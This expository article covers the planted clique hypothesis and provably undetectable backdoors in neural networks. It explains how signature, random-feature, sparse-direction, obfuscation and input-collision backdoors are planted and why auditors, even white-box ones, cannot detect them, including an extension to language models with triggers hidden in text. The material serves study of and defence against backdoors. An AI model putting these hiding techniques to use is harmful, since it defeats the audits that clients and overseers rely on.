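Several fast methods work when k is a fixed multiple of √n. One uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of +1s and −1s, which measures how strongly a single pattern across the vertices shows up in the whole table. In a graph with 10,000 vertices and no planted clique, this eigenvalue is about 200. Planting a 300-vertex clique raises it to about 333. The increase disappears when the clique has fewer than about √n vertices. In 2015 Deshpande and Montanari lowered the limit to 0.61√n with a form of belief propagation that takes little more time than reading the graph.

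Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, improved on this in September by choosing which shapes to count. Suppose that k = λ√n and that a family contains about cᵛ × v! connected shapes on v labeled vertices, where v grows slowly with n. Counting all of these shapes gives a squared ratio of about (cλ²)ᵛ in the low-degree calculation. This ratio grows with v when λ exceeds 1/√c, so a richer family detects smaller cliques. For trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, c is e and the limit is 1/√e, or 0.61, the same as for belief propagation. For a somewhat richer family that includes some cycles, c is about 9.07 and the limit falls to 0.332.

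The shapes are hard to count quickly. Kunisky and Mao count those in the richer family in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices, which they put at n^2.37. The best earlier method took n³ at the same clique size. In October OpenAI lowered the time for matrix multiplication to about n^2.25. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the computer-checked proof among hundreds of new AI results. Other algorithms by Kunisky and Mao handle any fixed λ above zero, but each halving of λ multiplies the running time by about n. For a clique of size 0.076√n, for example, the time is about n^4.2, compared with n⁵ for the best earlier method.

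These results show why a statement about growing n may not imply that a clique is hard to find in a graph of fixed size. The 40-clique in the example has λ = 0.4. Two vertices picked at random both lie in it about once in 64,000 tries. When they do, their common neighbors include the other 38 clique vertices but only about a quarter of the ordinary ones, which leaves about 2,530 vertices. In this smaller graph, λ is 0.76, above the belief-propagation limit. If that limit holds approximately at this size, tens of thousands of quick runs would find the clique without listing 2 × 10²⁰ cliques.

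The same trick fails as the graph grows. A 40-vertex clique in a 10,000-vertex graph has size about n^0.4. At that same scaling, a graph with a trillion vertices has a clique of about 63,000, and λ is only 0.063. The solver then has to start from seven clique vertices instead of two, and seven random vertices all lie in the clique about once in 10⁵⁰ tries.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

Under the planted clique hypothesis, in the form Havlicek and colleagues use, the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to zero for cliques of size k = n^(1/2−ε), with any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Exhaustive search still detects these cliques, because n^(1/2−ε) exceeds 2 log₂ n by an arbitrarily large factor as n grows.

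Nobody has proved this hypothesis. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks in effect whether we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check. If the answer were yes, a fast algorithm could decide whether a graph has a clique of a given size, and so detect any planted clique larger than the natural ones. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, says that P versus NP was still open in December 2026 and that AI is not expected to settle it quickly.

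The evidence for the hypothesis is that many known kinds of algorithm fail, in several cases provably. One is the Metropolis process, a random walk that adds vertices to a clique or drops them, favoring larger cliques. In 1992 Jerrum showed that it fails to find planted cliques of size well below √n. But Kunisky and Mao point out that it fails even when the clique's size is a fixed multiple of √n, where other fast algorithms succeed, so its failure is weak evidence that no better algorithm exists.

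Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms cover a much wider range of methods. But these algorithms query random samples, and a planted clique instance is a single graph, so the bounds apply to related versions of the problem in which the tester can draw many samples.

More evidence comes from sum-of-squares programs, a family of convex optimization problems that become more powerful and slower to solve as a parameter d increases. Kunisky and Mao report that a program with running time n^(O(d)) provably cannot find cliques of up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) vertices, for some constant c. For any fixed d and ε > 0, this covers cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices once n is large enough, but it leaves open whether the program can succeed in a narrow range just below √n.

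The low-degree calculation shows that every polynomial of small degree also fails. These results overlap, however. The low-degree method grew out of the work on sum-of-squares bounds for planted clique, as Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) recount in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*. A new kind of algorithm could also escape all of these bounds, as Gaussian elimination escapes the statistical-query bounds for some constraint problems.

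*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, describes an OpenAI algorithm that disproves another widely used hardness assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. This 1999 hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential, and exhaustive search already finds planted cliques in the much shorter time n^(O(log n)), so the algorithm does not give a fast test for them. But many results about the difficulty of finding cliques in arbitrary graphs depended on the hypothesis.

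Researchers still rely on the planted clique hypothesis, for instance to show that sparse principal component analysis, the statistical problem of finding a hidden direction in data, is computationally hard. Ghosal and colleagues used a stronger version of the hypothesis, together with an assumption about noisy linear equations, to build a public-key encryption scheme. They also note that Hirahara and Shimizu had reduced finding the clique to detecting it, so a fast method for either task would yield a fast method for the other.

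If the hypothesis holds, fast certification is also impossible, because a useful fast certifier would also work as a fast test. It is not known whether quantum computers could do better.

### The best fast test and harder plantings

The hypothesis says that fast tests do badly, but not how badly. Nagda and Raghavendra answered this under a mild version of it, which only assumes that no fast test has an advantage above 1/8. They measure advantage on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the one used here, and prove that for cliques of n^(1/2−α) vertices, with α between 0 and 1/2, no fast test can do better than about

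k² / (√π × n)

On the scale from 0 to 1, the limit is k²/(2√π × n). Counting edges reaches this limit, so no fast test is noticeably better when n is large. For k = 40 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.045, close to the 0.044 in the table, although the theorem applies only as n grows.

The proof turns a slightly better test into a much better one. It starts with a graph that may contain a larger planted clique, still well below √n in size. It keeps each vertex with a small probability, then flips a new coin to decide whether each pair of vertices is connected, unless both were kept. A purely random graph stays purely random, while the larger planted clique shrinks to a smaller one. We can therefore make many randomized copies of a single graph, run the supposed test on each and average the answers.

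Before averaging, Nagda and Raghavendra subtract the part of the test's answer that a low-degree polynomial can explain. The rest depends on patterns that involve several vertices, and a pattern survives in a copy only if all its vertices do. The contributions of these patterns almost cancel in the average on graphs without a planted clique, but they don't cancel on planted graphs if the original test was better than every low-degree polynomial. The averaged answer would then detect the larger clique with an advantage that does not shrink as n grows. An earlier theorem by Hirahara and Shimizu shows that the hypothesis rules this out.

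Adding edges in the usual way thus leaves a small trace in the edge count, which Nagda and Raghavendra also show how to remove. In the example with a 40-clique, discarding the 5 percent of planted graphs with the most edges would bring the average number of edges back to that of honest graphs. This crude correction would leave another trace, because very high edge counts would never occur. Their method instead accepts each planted graph with a probability set so that the average of every polynomial up to a chosen degree matches its average over honest graphs, and then randomizes the result slightly. It still accepts almost every graph, so the corrected distribution is very close to the original planted one.

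If the planted clique hypothesis holds, this yields, for any chosen power D, a planted distribution on which every fast test's advantage shrinks faster than 1/nᴰ. Each D needs its own distribution, and the planter can generate the graphs in polynomial time, though that time grows steeply with D. Exhaustive search still detects the planting, because each graph contains a clique of at least n^(1/2−α) vertices, far larger than chance would produce in a large graph.

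## Backdoors in random weights that fast tests miss

If the planted clique hypothesis holds, someone can hide a structure in a graph that no fast test will find. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under hardness assumptions, that the same is possible in two kinds of neural network with a random first layer. One of the proofs relies on the planted clique hypothesis.

### A definition relative to a training algorithm

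In their definition, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces the honest training algorithm, Train, and returns a classifier and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to change a given input slightly so that the classifier's output flips. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every distribution of training data, no polynomial-time test can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's with more than a negligible advantage.

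If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, or measuring accuracy would expose it. Suppose Train's classifiers are also always robust, meaning that no small change to an input can reverse the answer. Backdoor's classifiers could still have answers that a small change reverses at every input, and no efficient test would detect the difference. No efficient procedure could therefore usefully certify that Train's classifiers are robust.

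The definition compares Backdoor only with Train, so a claim of undetectability means nothing until someone specifies Train. A graph in which 60 percent of the pairs have an edge is suspicious if the honest procedure flips a fair coin for each pair, but ordinary if the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Similarly, a network can look like the product of one training algorithm but obviously not of another. A bank that lets its contractor choose the architecture and training method has not specified Train, so it has no null distribution to compare its model with.

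### Digital signatures

The signature construction gives a black-box undetectable backdoor for every training algorithm. It adds a procedure beside the trained classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. The weights contain only a public key, which cannot be used to produce signatures, so even someone who has read the weights and seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. A cruder version would check for a secret n-bit pattern, which a given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who read the weights could copy the pattern. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers regard this as a minimal assumption.

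The checking procedure stays visible in the weights because ordinary training never produces such a component. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, for instance, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the backdoor for image classifiers as a separate circuit beside an ordinary network. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to write the check for one signature scheme as a four-layer network, which would look more like the rest of a model, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed. Further training usually doesn't remove the check, because its weights never respond to ordinary inputs and training on those inputs gives no signal to change them.

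### Networks with a random first layer

Goldwasser and colleagues chose networks in which most of the weights are random anyway, so that they could hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor. In a random-features network, the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and never changes it. Only the last layer, which combines the outputs of the hidden units, depends on the data. Rahimi and Recht showed in 2007 that such networks can match some slower and more elaborate methods.

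Each hidden unit has a vector of weights g, with one entry for each number in the input. An honest trainer draws every entry independently from the standard normal distribution. The planter draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret direction, but otherwise follows the same procedure.

Any test for such a backdoor could also be used to tell planted vectors from Gaussian ones. Given a list of vectors from an unknown source, a tester could install them as a first layer, fit the last layer in the prescribed way and run the test on the resulting network. Gaussian vectors would produce exactly an honest network, and planted vectors exactly a backdoored one, so the test would have the same advantage on the vectors as on the networks. A fast test can therefore detect the backdoor only if a fast test can tell the two sources of vectors apart. The training data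 and the last layer don't make detection any easier, even if the trainer fits the last layer by a method designed for robustness.

### A hidden periodic direction

In a network with random Fourier features, a hidden unit turns the input x into

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and b is a random shift. The classifier answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines. In the planted version, there is a secret vector s for which ⟨g, s⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −12.5. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period and so reverses its sign. The weighted sum then changes sign too, and with it the answer.

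Honest weight vectors form a round cloud of points. The planted ones form a cloud that looks the same from almost every angle, but along s it consists of thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The problem of detecting them is a variant of continuous learning with errors. In that problem, a tester receives Gaussian vectors y, each with a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is purely random, or

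z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ sets how closely the layers are spaced, e is a small random error and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part counts. The backdoor uses vectors for which z would be close to 1/2.

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and the secret vector s involves 100 of them. In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, s then has length 2√100 = 20. The weight vectors form a cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and within it they lie in layers 1/20 apart along s. A tester who knew s could measure each weight vector along it and see the layers. Without s, a spectral test, which looks for a direction of unusual variance, finds nothing, because the variance along s differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Polynomials of degree up to 10,000 also have practically no advantage, according to the low-degree calculation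 used for cliques.

The evidence that every other fast test fails comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A standard hard problem is to estimate the distance between a lattice's closest points to within a polynomial factor. In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that a fast algorithm for continuous learning with errors would yield a fast quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice. This result requires noise that gives the layers some thickness, because without it a technique called lattice reduction can quickly find a hidden direction.

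This is a stronger kind of support than the planted clique hypothesis has, because that hypothesis is a direct assumption about random graphs. Here the proof assumes only that lattice problems are hard for some lattices, and it transfers that hardness to randomly drawn weights.

However, the guarantee is weaker for smaller triggers. In the example, the layers involve only 100 of the 10,000 inputs and the other weights are ordinary noise, so the proof relies on lattice problems in 100 dimensions. A trigger that changed fewer inputs would rely on smaller lattices, where the problems are easier. The theorem allows the number of inputs the trigger changes to be any fixed root of the total, such as the square root or the cube root, but it describes only what happens as the total grows, so it doesn't show that 100 dimensions are enough.

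### A hidden sparse direction

The other white-box construction uses ReLU units, which output ⟨g, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages the outputs of all its units and returns yes if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only value that training sets.

The planted weight vectors have variance 1 + θ, instead of 1, along a secret direction that involves only k of the d inputs. A larger θ means a stronger plant. The trigger adds a multiple of this direction to an input, which makes ⟨g, x⟩ vary more from unit to unit. Because ReLU units replace negative values with zero, this extra variation raises their average output. The trigger can therefore turn a no into a yes, but not the reverse.

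To detect the backdoor, a tester has to solve the sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most, and "sparse" means that the hidden direction involves few coordinates. Each hidden unit gives the tester one sample vector. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, n = 10,000 hidden units, and k = 20. We can then estimate, ignoring constant factors, how large θ must be for different tests to detect the backdoor.

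The plain eigenvalue test computes the variance of the samples in the direction where it is largest. With as many dimensions as samples, this maximum is close to 4 even for honest weights, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. This happens because, among so many directions, one fits the random fluctuations very well. The planted direction raises the maximum only if θ exceeds √(d/n), which is 1 here.

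A tester who knows that the direction is sparse can check the inputs one at a time. The extra variance is spread over 20 inputs, so it adds θ/20 to the variance of the weights on each of them. An estimate from n samples has a random error of about 1/√n, and the largest of d such errors is about √(ln d / n), or 0.03. The tester can detect the extra variance when θ/20 exceeds this largest error, so θ must be at least about 0.6.

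With unlimited time, the tester could examine every group of 20 inputs. In the group the backdoor uses, the full θ appears along a single direction instead of being split into twentieths. But there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ groups, and the highest variance among them will exceed 1 by about √(k ln d / n), or 0.14, by chance alone. No test works when θ is below roughly that value.

| Test | θ must exceed about | With d = n = 10,000 and k = 20 |
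|---|---|---|
| Any test, however slow | √(k ln d / n) | 0.14 |
| Known fast tests that use sparsity | k√(ln d / n) | 0.6 |
| Largest eigenvalue | √(d/n) | 1 |

Exhaustive search would thus detect a plant with θ = 0.3, but no known fast test would. The planted clique hypothesis gives reason to think that no such test exists, because researchers can convert a graph that may contain a planted clique into samples that may contain a hidden sparse direction. A fast test for the backdoor would then also detect cliques that, under the hypothesis, no fast test can detect.

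Goldwasser and colleagues state the hardness result for any bounded θ, with n proportional to d and k no larger than about √d. The thresholds in the table are stricter. If k grows more slowly than √d, the limit for fast sparse tests falls toward zero as the network grows. With 100 million inputs and as many hidden units, and k = 400, which is the same power of d as before, the limit is about 0.17 instead of 0.6. To keep the backdoor hidden, the planter then has to make θ smaller as the network grows, or let the trigger change close to √d inputs. In the network with 10,000 inputs and k = 100, checking inputs one at a time is worse than the eigenvalue test, and θ can come close to 1.

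### What the key adds

A backdoor can be perfectly hidden and still give its owner little advantage over an attacker without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they argued that their triggers are much smaller than the changes needed to fool a classifier naturally, which they put at about √d. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the owner of the Fourier-feature backdoor, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

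A rough calculation suggests why. In an honest Fourier-feature network, the hidden-layer outputs for two inputs at distance r have a correlation of e^(−2π²r²), which is about three in a billion at a distance of 1. If the trainer fitted the last layer in the usual way, an outsider who moves an input by that distance in a random direction will get an essentially random answer, which will differ from the original about half the time. A few attempts will usually be enough. The owner can reverse the answer every time with the same fixed change, the secret trigger, but its length in the earlier example is 20, much larger than the change an outsider needs.

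The ReLU construction has a similar weakness. For an input of length 1, the hidden units' average output is about 0.40, and in an honest network it grows in proportion to the input's length. With θ = 0.5, adding three times the secret direction raises the average to about 1.52. Multiplying the whole input by four changes it by the same distance and raises the average to 1.60 without the key. The key helps more if the attacker may change only 20 entries of the input, since changing 20 random entries by the same total distance raises the average to about 1.26. Goldwasser and colleagues meant this construction as an illustration and did not try to optimize it.

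In both white-box constructions, the trigger adds the same secret direction to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the direction by subtracting one from the other. An auditor with such a pair could then measure the weight vectors along that direction and confirm the plant. Examples don't reveal the signature backdoor's secret, but a white-box auditor can find that backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training procedure can be both hidden from white-box auditors and impossible to copy from examples.

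Both white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never changed. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. Others have since adapted the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers. In the networks the theorems cover, a client could supply the data and demand proof that the contractor ran exactly the prescribed algorithm, and the contractor could still plant the backdoor unless the client also certified the random numbers.

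### Hiding the mechanism by obfuscation

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) obtained a much more general white-box result by changing what counts as honest training. In their setup, an honest company trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The company converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

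The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no fast test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee doesn't apply directly to a backdoored circuit and a clean one, because their outputs differ on triggered inputs, so the proof uses an intermediate circuit.

The backdoored circuit contains a long number that a pseudorandom generator produced from a short secret seed, and the backdoor opens only for someone who supplies a matching seed. In the intermediate circuit, the number is truly random. If the seed has 128 bits and the number has 256, at most one in 2¹²⁸ possible numbers can be generated from a seed, so the intermediate circuit's backdoor almost certainly never opens. The intermediate circuit then behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable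 to fast tests. Fast tests also can't tell the intermediate circuit from the backdoored one, because that would require telling a pseudorandom number from a truly random one. Any fast test that could tell the clean circuit from the backdoored one would have to tell the intermediate circuit from one of them.

Adding a signature check makes the backdoor impossible to copy from examples, so this construction combines the advantages of the earlier ones. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend it to language models, where the trigger is a message hidden in ordinary-looking text.

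Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe theirs as inefficient and far from practical. The result depends on honest companies obfuscating their models in the same way. An auditor who expects ordinary trained weights could reject an obfuscated network, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

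All of these results would fail if the underlying problems turned out to be easy, and AI has recently changed what is known about several such problems. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

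Most of those standards rely on lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists three: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA. They use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the cryptography faster. A fast algorithm for every lattice would also work on structured ones, so the assumption behind the Fourier-feature backdoor holds as long as the standards' lattice problems stay hard. A weakness in structured lattices may not extend to others, so the assumption could hold even if the standards were broken.

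Anthropic found such a weakness in November, and the joint statement describes it as unrelated to the new ones. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices that runs in time n^(O(log n)), the same form as exhaustive search for a planted clique. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve. It also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so this algorithm does not refute its assumption.

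The signature backdoor is less exposed because it needs only some secure signature scheme. If one scheme were broken, the backdoor could be built with another, but outsiders could forge triggers for any network that already contained the broken one. The joint statement doesn't show whether obfuscation is affected, because it doesn't identify the weak algorithms and the post-quantum exemption doesn't cover every assumption that obfuscation may need.

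The ReLU backdoor depends on the planted clique hypothesis, which the announcement doesn't address. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm doesn't threaten the backdoor in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

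## Backdoors in random weights that no test can see

A test with enough computing time can detect the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that is almost undetectable by any test, even one that reads every weight and has unlimited computing time. The proof that it is hidden requires no hardness assumption. But it gives its owner a different and more limited power, the ability to make two different inputs produce almost the same output.

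### Colliding inputs

The network's first layer multiplies an input of n numbers by a matrix A of random weights and produces m outputs, where m is smaller than n. The trainer draws these weights from the standard normal distribution and never changes them. The trainer can train the later layers, which turn the m outputs into the network's answer.

The secret is a sign vector z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. Each output of the first layer has n weights, which z divides into a plus group and a minus group. For every output, the two groups have almost the same sum, so the first layer maps z almost to zero. Because the layer only multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, it passes almost the same m numbers to the later layers for an input x and the altered input x + z. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs colliding.

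A collision is a large change to a neural network's input that alters the output very little. For example, it could cause a false match in a system that compares photographs by the network's outputs for them. Research on fooling neural networks has mostly studied small input changes that alter the output a lot.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs. Adding a random sign vector to an input changes each output by about 100. The trainer can plant a sign vector z that changes every output by less than 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸.

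### Why the plant is hidden

Honest matrices contain such vectors too. A random sign vector keeps one output within that limit with probability 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰, and the probability for all 100 outputs is that number to the 100th power. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign vectors, so an honest matrix has on average about 2 × 10²⁰ that keep all 100 outputs within the limit. The planter adds nothing unusual to the network but knows one of these vectors, which nobody knows how to find quickly.

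To plant z, the trainer picks it first and then draws the weights at random on the condition that z works. As with planted solutions to constraint problems, this multiplies the honest probability density of each matrix A by N(A)/E[N], where N(A) is its number of working vectors. The plant is therefore well hidden if N(A) barely varies between honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this with the second-moment method, which looks at pairs of sign vectors. Two vectors that agree on exactly half of their entries produce independent outputs, so whether one works has no bearing on whether the other does. For other pairs, let ρ be the share of entries on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. Such a pair is more likely to work together than two independent vectors would be, by a factor of at most

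(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2)

Two random vectors with 10,000 entries typically have a ρ of about 0.01, which makes this factor about 1.005. Nearly identical vectors have a much larger factor, but they are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average, which is about 1/√(1 − m/n), or also 1.005. The second-moment bound then limits the advantage of any test to about 0.036. In general, the total variation distance is at most of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes quickly as m grows.

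Physicists and mathematicians had studied the same matrices for other reasons. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, introduced a simplified model of a neural network that stores random patterns. In that model the patterns are the rows of the matrix, the sign vector holds the network's weights, and every row's product with the vector must lie within κ√n of zero, for a chosen κ. Subject to a numerical hypothesis, they showed that solutions stop existing when m/n exceeds

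−ln 2 / ln Pr(|Z| ≤ κ)

where Z is a standard normal number. For κ = 1, that is 1.816 patterns per weight. They also conjectured that planted and honest matrices are contiguous below this limit.

*Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* settled the conjecture for matrices of +1s and −1s. It shows that when m/n stays fixed, N/E[N] tends to a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normally distributed). The spread of that distribution doesn't shrink as the matrix grows, so a test can keep a small constant advantage however large the matrix gets. The distance tends to zero only if m grows more slowly than n, which is the case Bogdanov and colleagues analyze.

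Knowing z would not help an auditor answer this statistical question, because each working vector of a planted matrix is equally likely to be the one the trainer started from.

### A fast test with a small advantage

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a distance of order √(m/n) is unavoidable for their construction, and that a fast test achieves it. The test sums the squares of all the weights. In an honest matrix, this sum averages mn. In a planted matrix, each row has almost no component along z, so it varies in n − 1 independent directions instead of n. This lowers the average by about 1 per row, or m in total. The sum's standard deviation is √(2mn), and the best threshold gives an advantage of about 0.28√(m/n).

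| Inputs (n) | Outputs (m) | Average sum in an honest matrix | Standard deviation | Drop caused by planting | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 1,414 | 100 | 0.028 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 44,721 | 1,000 | 0.009 |

In both rows, m is the square root of n. Using a hundred times as many inputs reduces the advantage only by a factor of about three. If m remained the square root of n, the network would need about 6 × 10²¹ inputs to bring the advantage below one in a million. Cryptographers normally require the advantage to shrink faster than every power of 1/n, and this one does not.

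The difference hardly helps an auditor who has only one model. With 10,000 inputs, the test is wrong 48.6 percent of the time if planted and honest models are equally common. An auditor who could examine 2,000 models from the same trainer, each with a separately drawn and planted first layer, would do much better, because the models' average would be more than three standard deviations too low.

The trace exists because N(A) varies a little. In some hash functions from number theory, every instance has the same number of solutions, so planting leaves no trace. Real-valued weights lack that symmetry, and most of the variation comes from their overall size, which is why such a crude test does so well. In a matrix of +1s and −1s, the sum of squares is always mn, so the test is useless. The lognormal formula gives a best possible advantage of about 0.002 for these matrices when m/n is 0.01, compared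 with 0.028 for normally distributed weights.

### How much the key is worth

Outsiders can outdo the owner of the Fourier-feature backdoor, so Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference in output that a fast attacker without the key can achieve between two distinct inputs. The denominator is the largest difference the owner gets by adding z. The key is useful if the ratio exceeds 1.

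If an outsider changes a single input by 1, each first-layer output changes by about 1. To change every input, an outsider can go through them one at a time, choosing the sign of each change to keep the accumulated changes in the outputs small. In the layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this greedy method moves each output by about 6. That is much less than the 100 for random signs, but still far more than 10⁻²⁸.

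Lattice problems give a reason to think that outsiders can't do much better. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed how to turn a fast solver for random matrices into a fast algorithm for finding short vectors in any lattice. A lattice divides space into identical cells. The algorithm draws random points from a distribution so wide that their positions within the cells look uniformly random, whatever the lattice. It then gives the solver a random matrix with these positions as its columns. If the solver finds signs that make the columns nearly cancel when added, adding the original points with the same signs and slightly correcting the sum gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones the algorithm started with.

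If lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time attacker can bring every output below 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε > 0, as m grows. This holds for all whole-number changes of bounded size, not only for sign vectors. The single-input change already comes close to that limit. The owner's outputs shrink in proportion to √n/2^(n/m).

The reduction is informative only when n is much larger than m, and Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where the two grow in proportion. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence for that case by showing that groups of very good solutions never lie at certain angles to one another. Researchers regard such a pattern as a general obstacle to stable algorithms, whose answers change little when a single number in the matrix changes. The paper uses the pattern to show that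 algorithms must fail if they settle the entries one by one, as the greedy method does, and commit in advance to the approximate length of the solution. Unstable algorithms could still succeed.

For a network with d layers, the strength is at least of order

aᵈ × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2 + ε) × γ^(d−1))

Here a is the smaller of the two slopes of the network's activation function, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer may stretch different directions. In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰. If we ignore constants and the small ε, the first layer contributes a strength of about 10²⁷. Leaky ReLU, a common activation function, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of up to 100. A ten-layer network whose later layers stretch all directions equally still has a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷, but at 14 layers the guarantee drops below 1. The true loss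 may be smaller, because the proof assumes the worst case at every layer.

Numerical precision sets a tighter limit. The theorem allows weights with as many digits as necessary, but computers usually store them in 32 bits or fewer. Rounding the planted weights to 32 bits would change each output for z by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is far larger than the planted 10⁻²⁸. The owner would still have an advantage of several hundred thousand times over someone who changes one input. With common 16-bit formats, the error is between 0.02 and 0.2, which removes most of that advantage.

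If someone found a fast lattice algorithm, the plant would stay hidden, because the proof of that doesn't involve lattices, but outsiders might be able to find working vectors of their own. Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices does not refute the assumption, which, like the one behind the Fourier-feature backdoor, concerns arbitrary lattices. CIRG says Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on mainstream systems based on either kind of lattice.

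### Three conditions on the network

The first condition is that the first layer is a compressing matrix of normally distributed weights that training doesn't change. Such layers have a legitimate use, because random projections reduce the size of data while roughly preserving distances between most points. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random compressing matrices would also work, but haven't proved it.

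The backdoor can stay hidden if the first layer is trained, but it probably won't work unless that layer is frozen. If a trainer starts from a planted matrix and trains every layer, the finished network is at least as hard to distinguish from an honest one as the starting matrix was, because later processing can't make the difference easier to detect. But training would probably destroy the collision. If it moved each of 10,000 weights by 0.001 in directions unrelated to z, the output for z would shift by about 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues do not show that the backdoor survives training of the first layer, which is standard in nearly all modern networks.

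The second condition is that the later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by much. If they stretched distances a lot, they could pull the owner's colliding pair apart. If they shrank them, outsiders might find collisions there without attacking the first layer. The condition rules out the ordinary ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and therefore most classifiers, which end by reducing many numbers to a few scores.

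Finally, inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. With n unknowns and only m equations, ordinary algebra finds real-valued vectors that the first layer maps to zero, and anyone could use them to make collisions. If the whole numbers could be arbitrarily large, an attacker could scale such a vector up until rounding its entries made no practical difference, but a limited range prevents this. Digital images and text already meet the condition, but many text networks first convert each token to a trained list of numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

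### The experiment with clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network has a frozen first layer with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and 256 outputs. The network produces an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures, instead of a category, because a classifier would have broken the second condition. A simple classifier using the embedding was right about 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the restrictions still allow some useful learning.

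In their illustration, they added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot. To keep the added pattern from pushing pixels out of range, they first had to make the pictures grayer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 percent.

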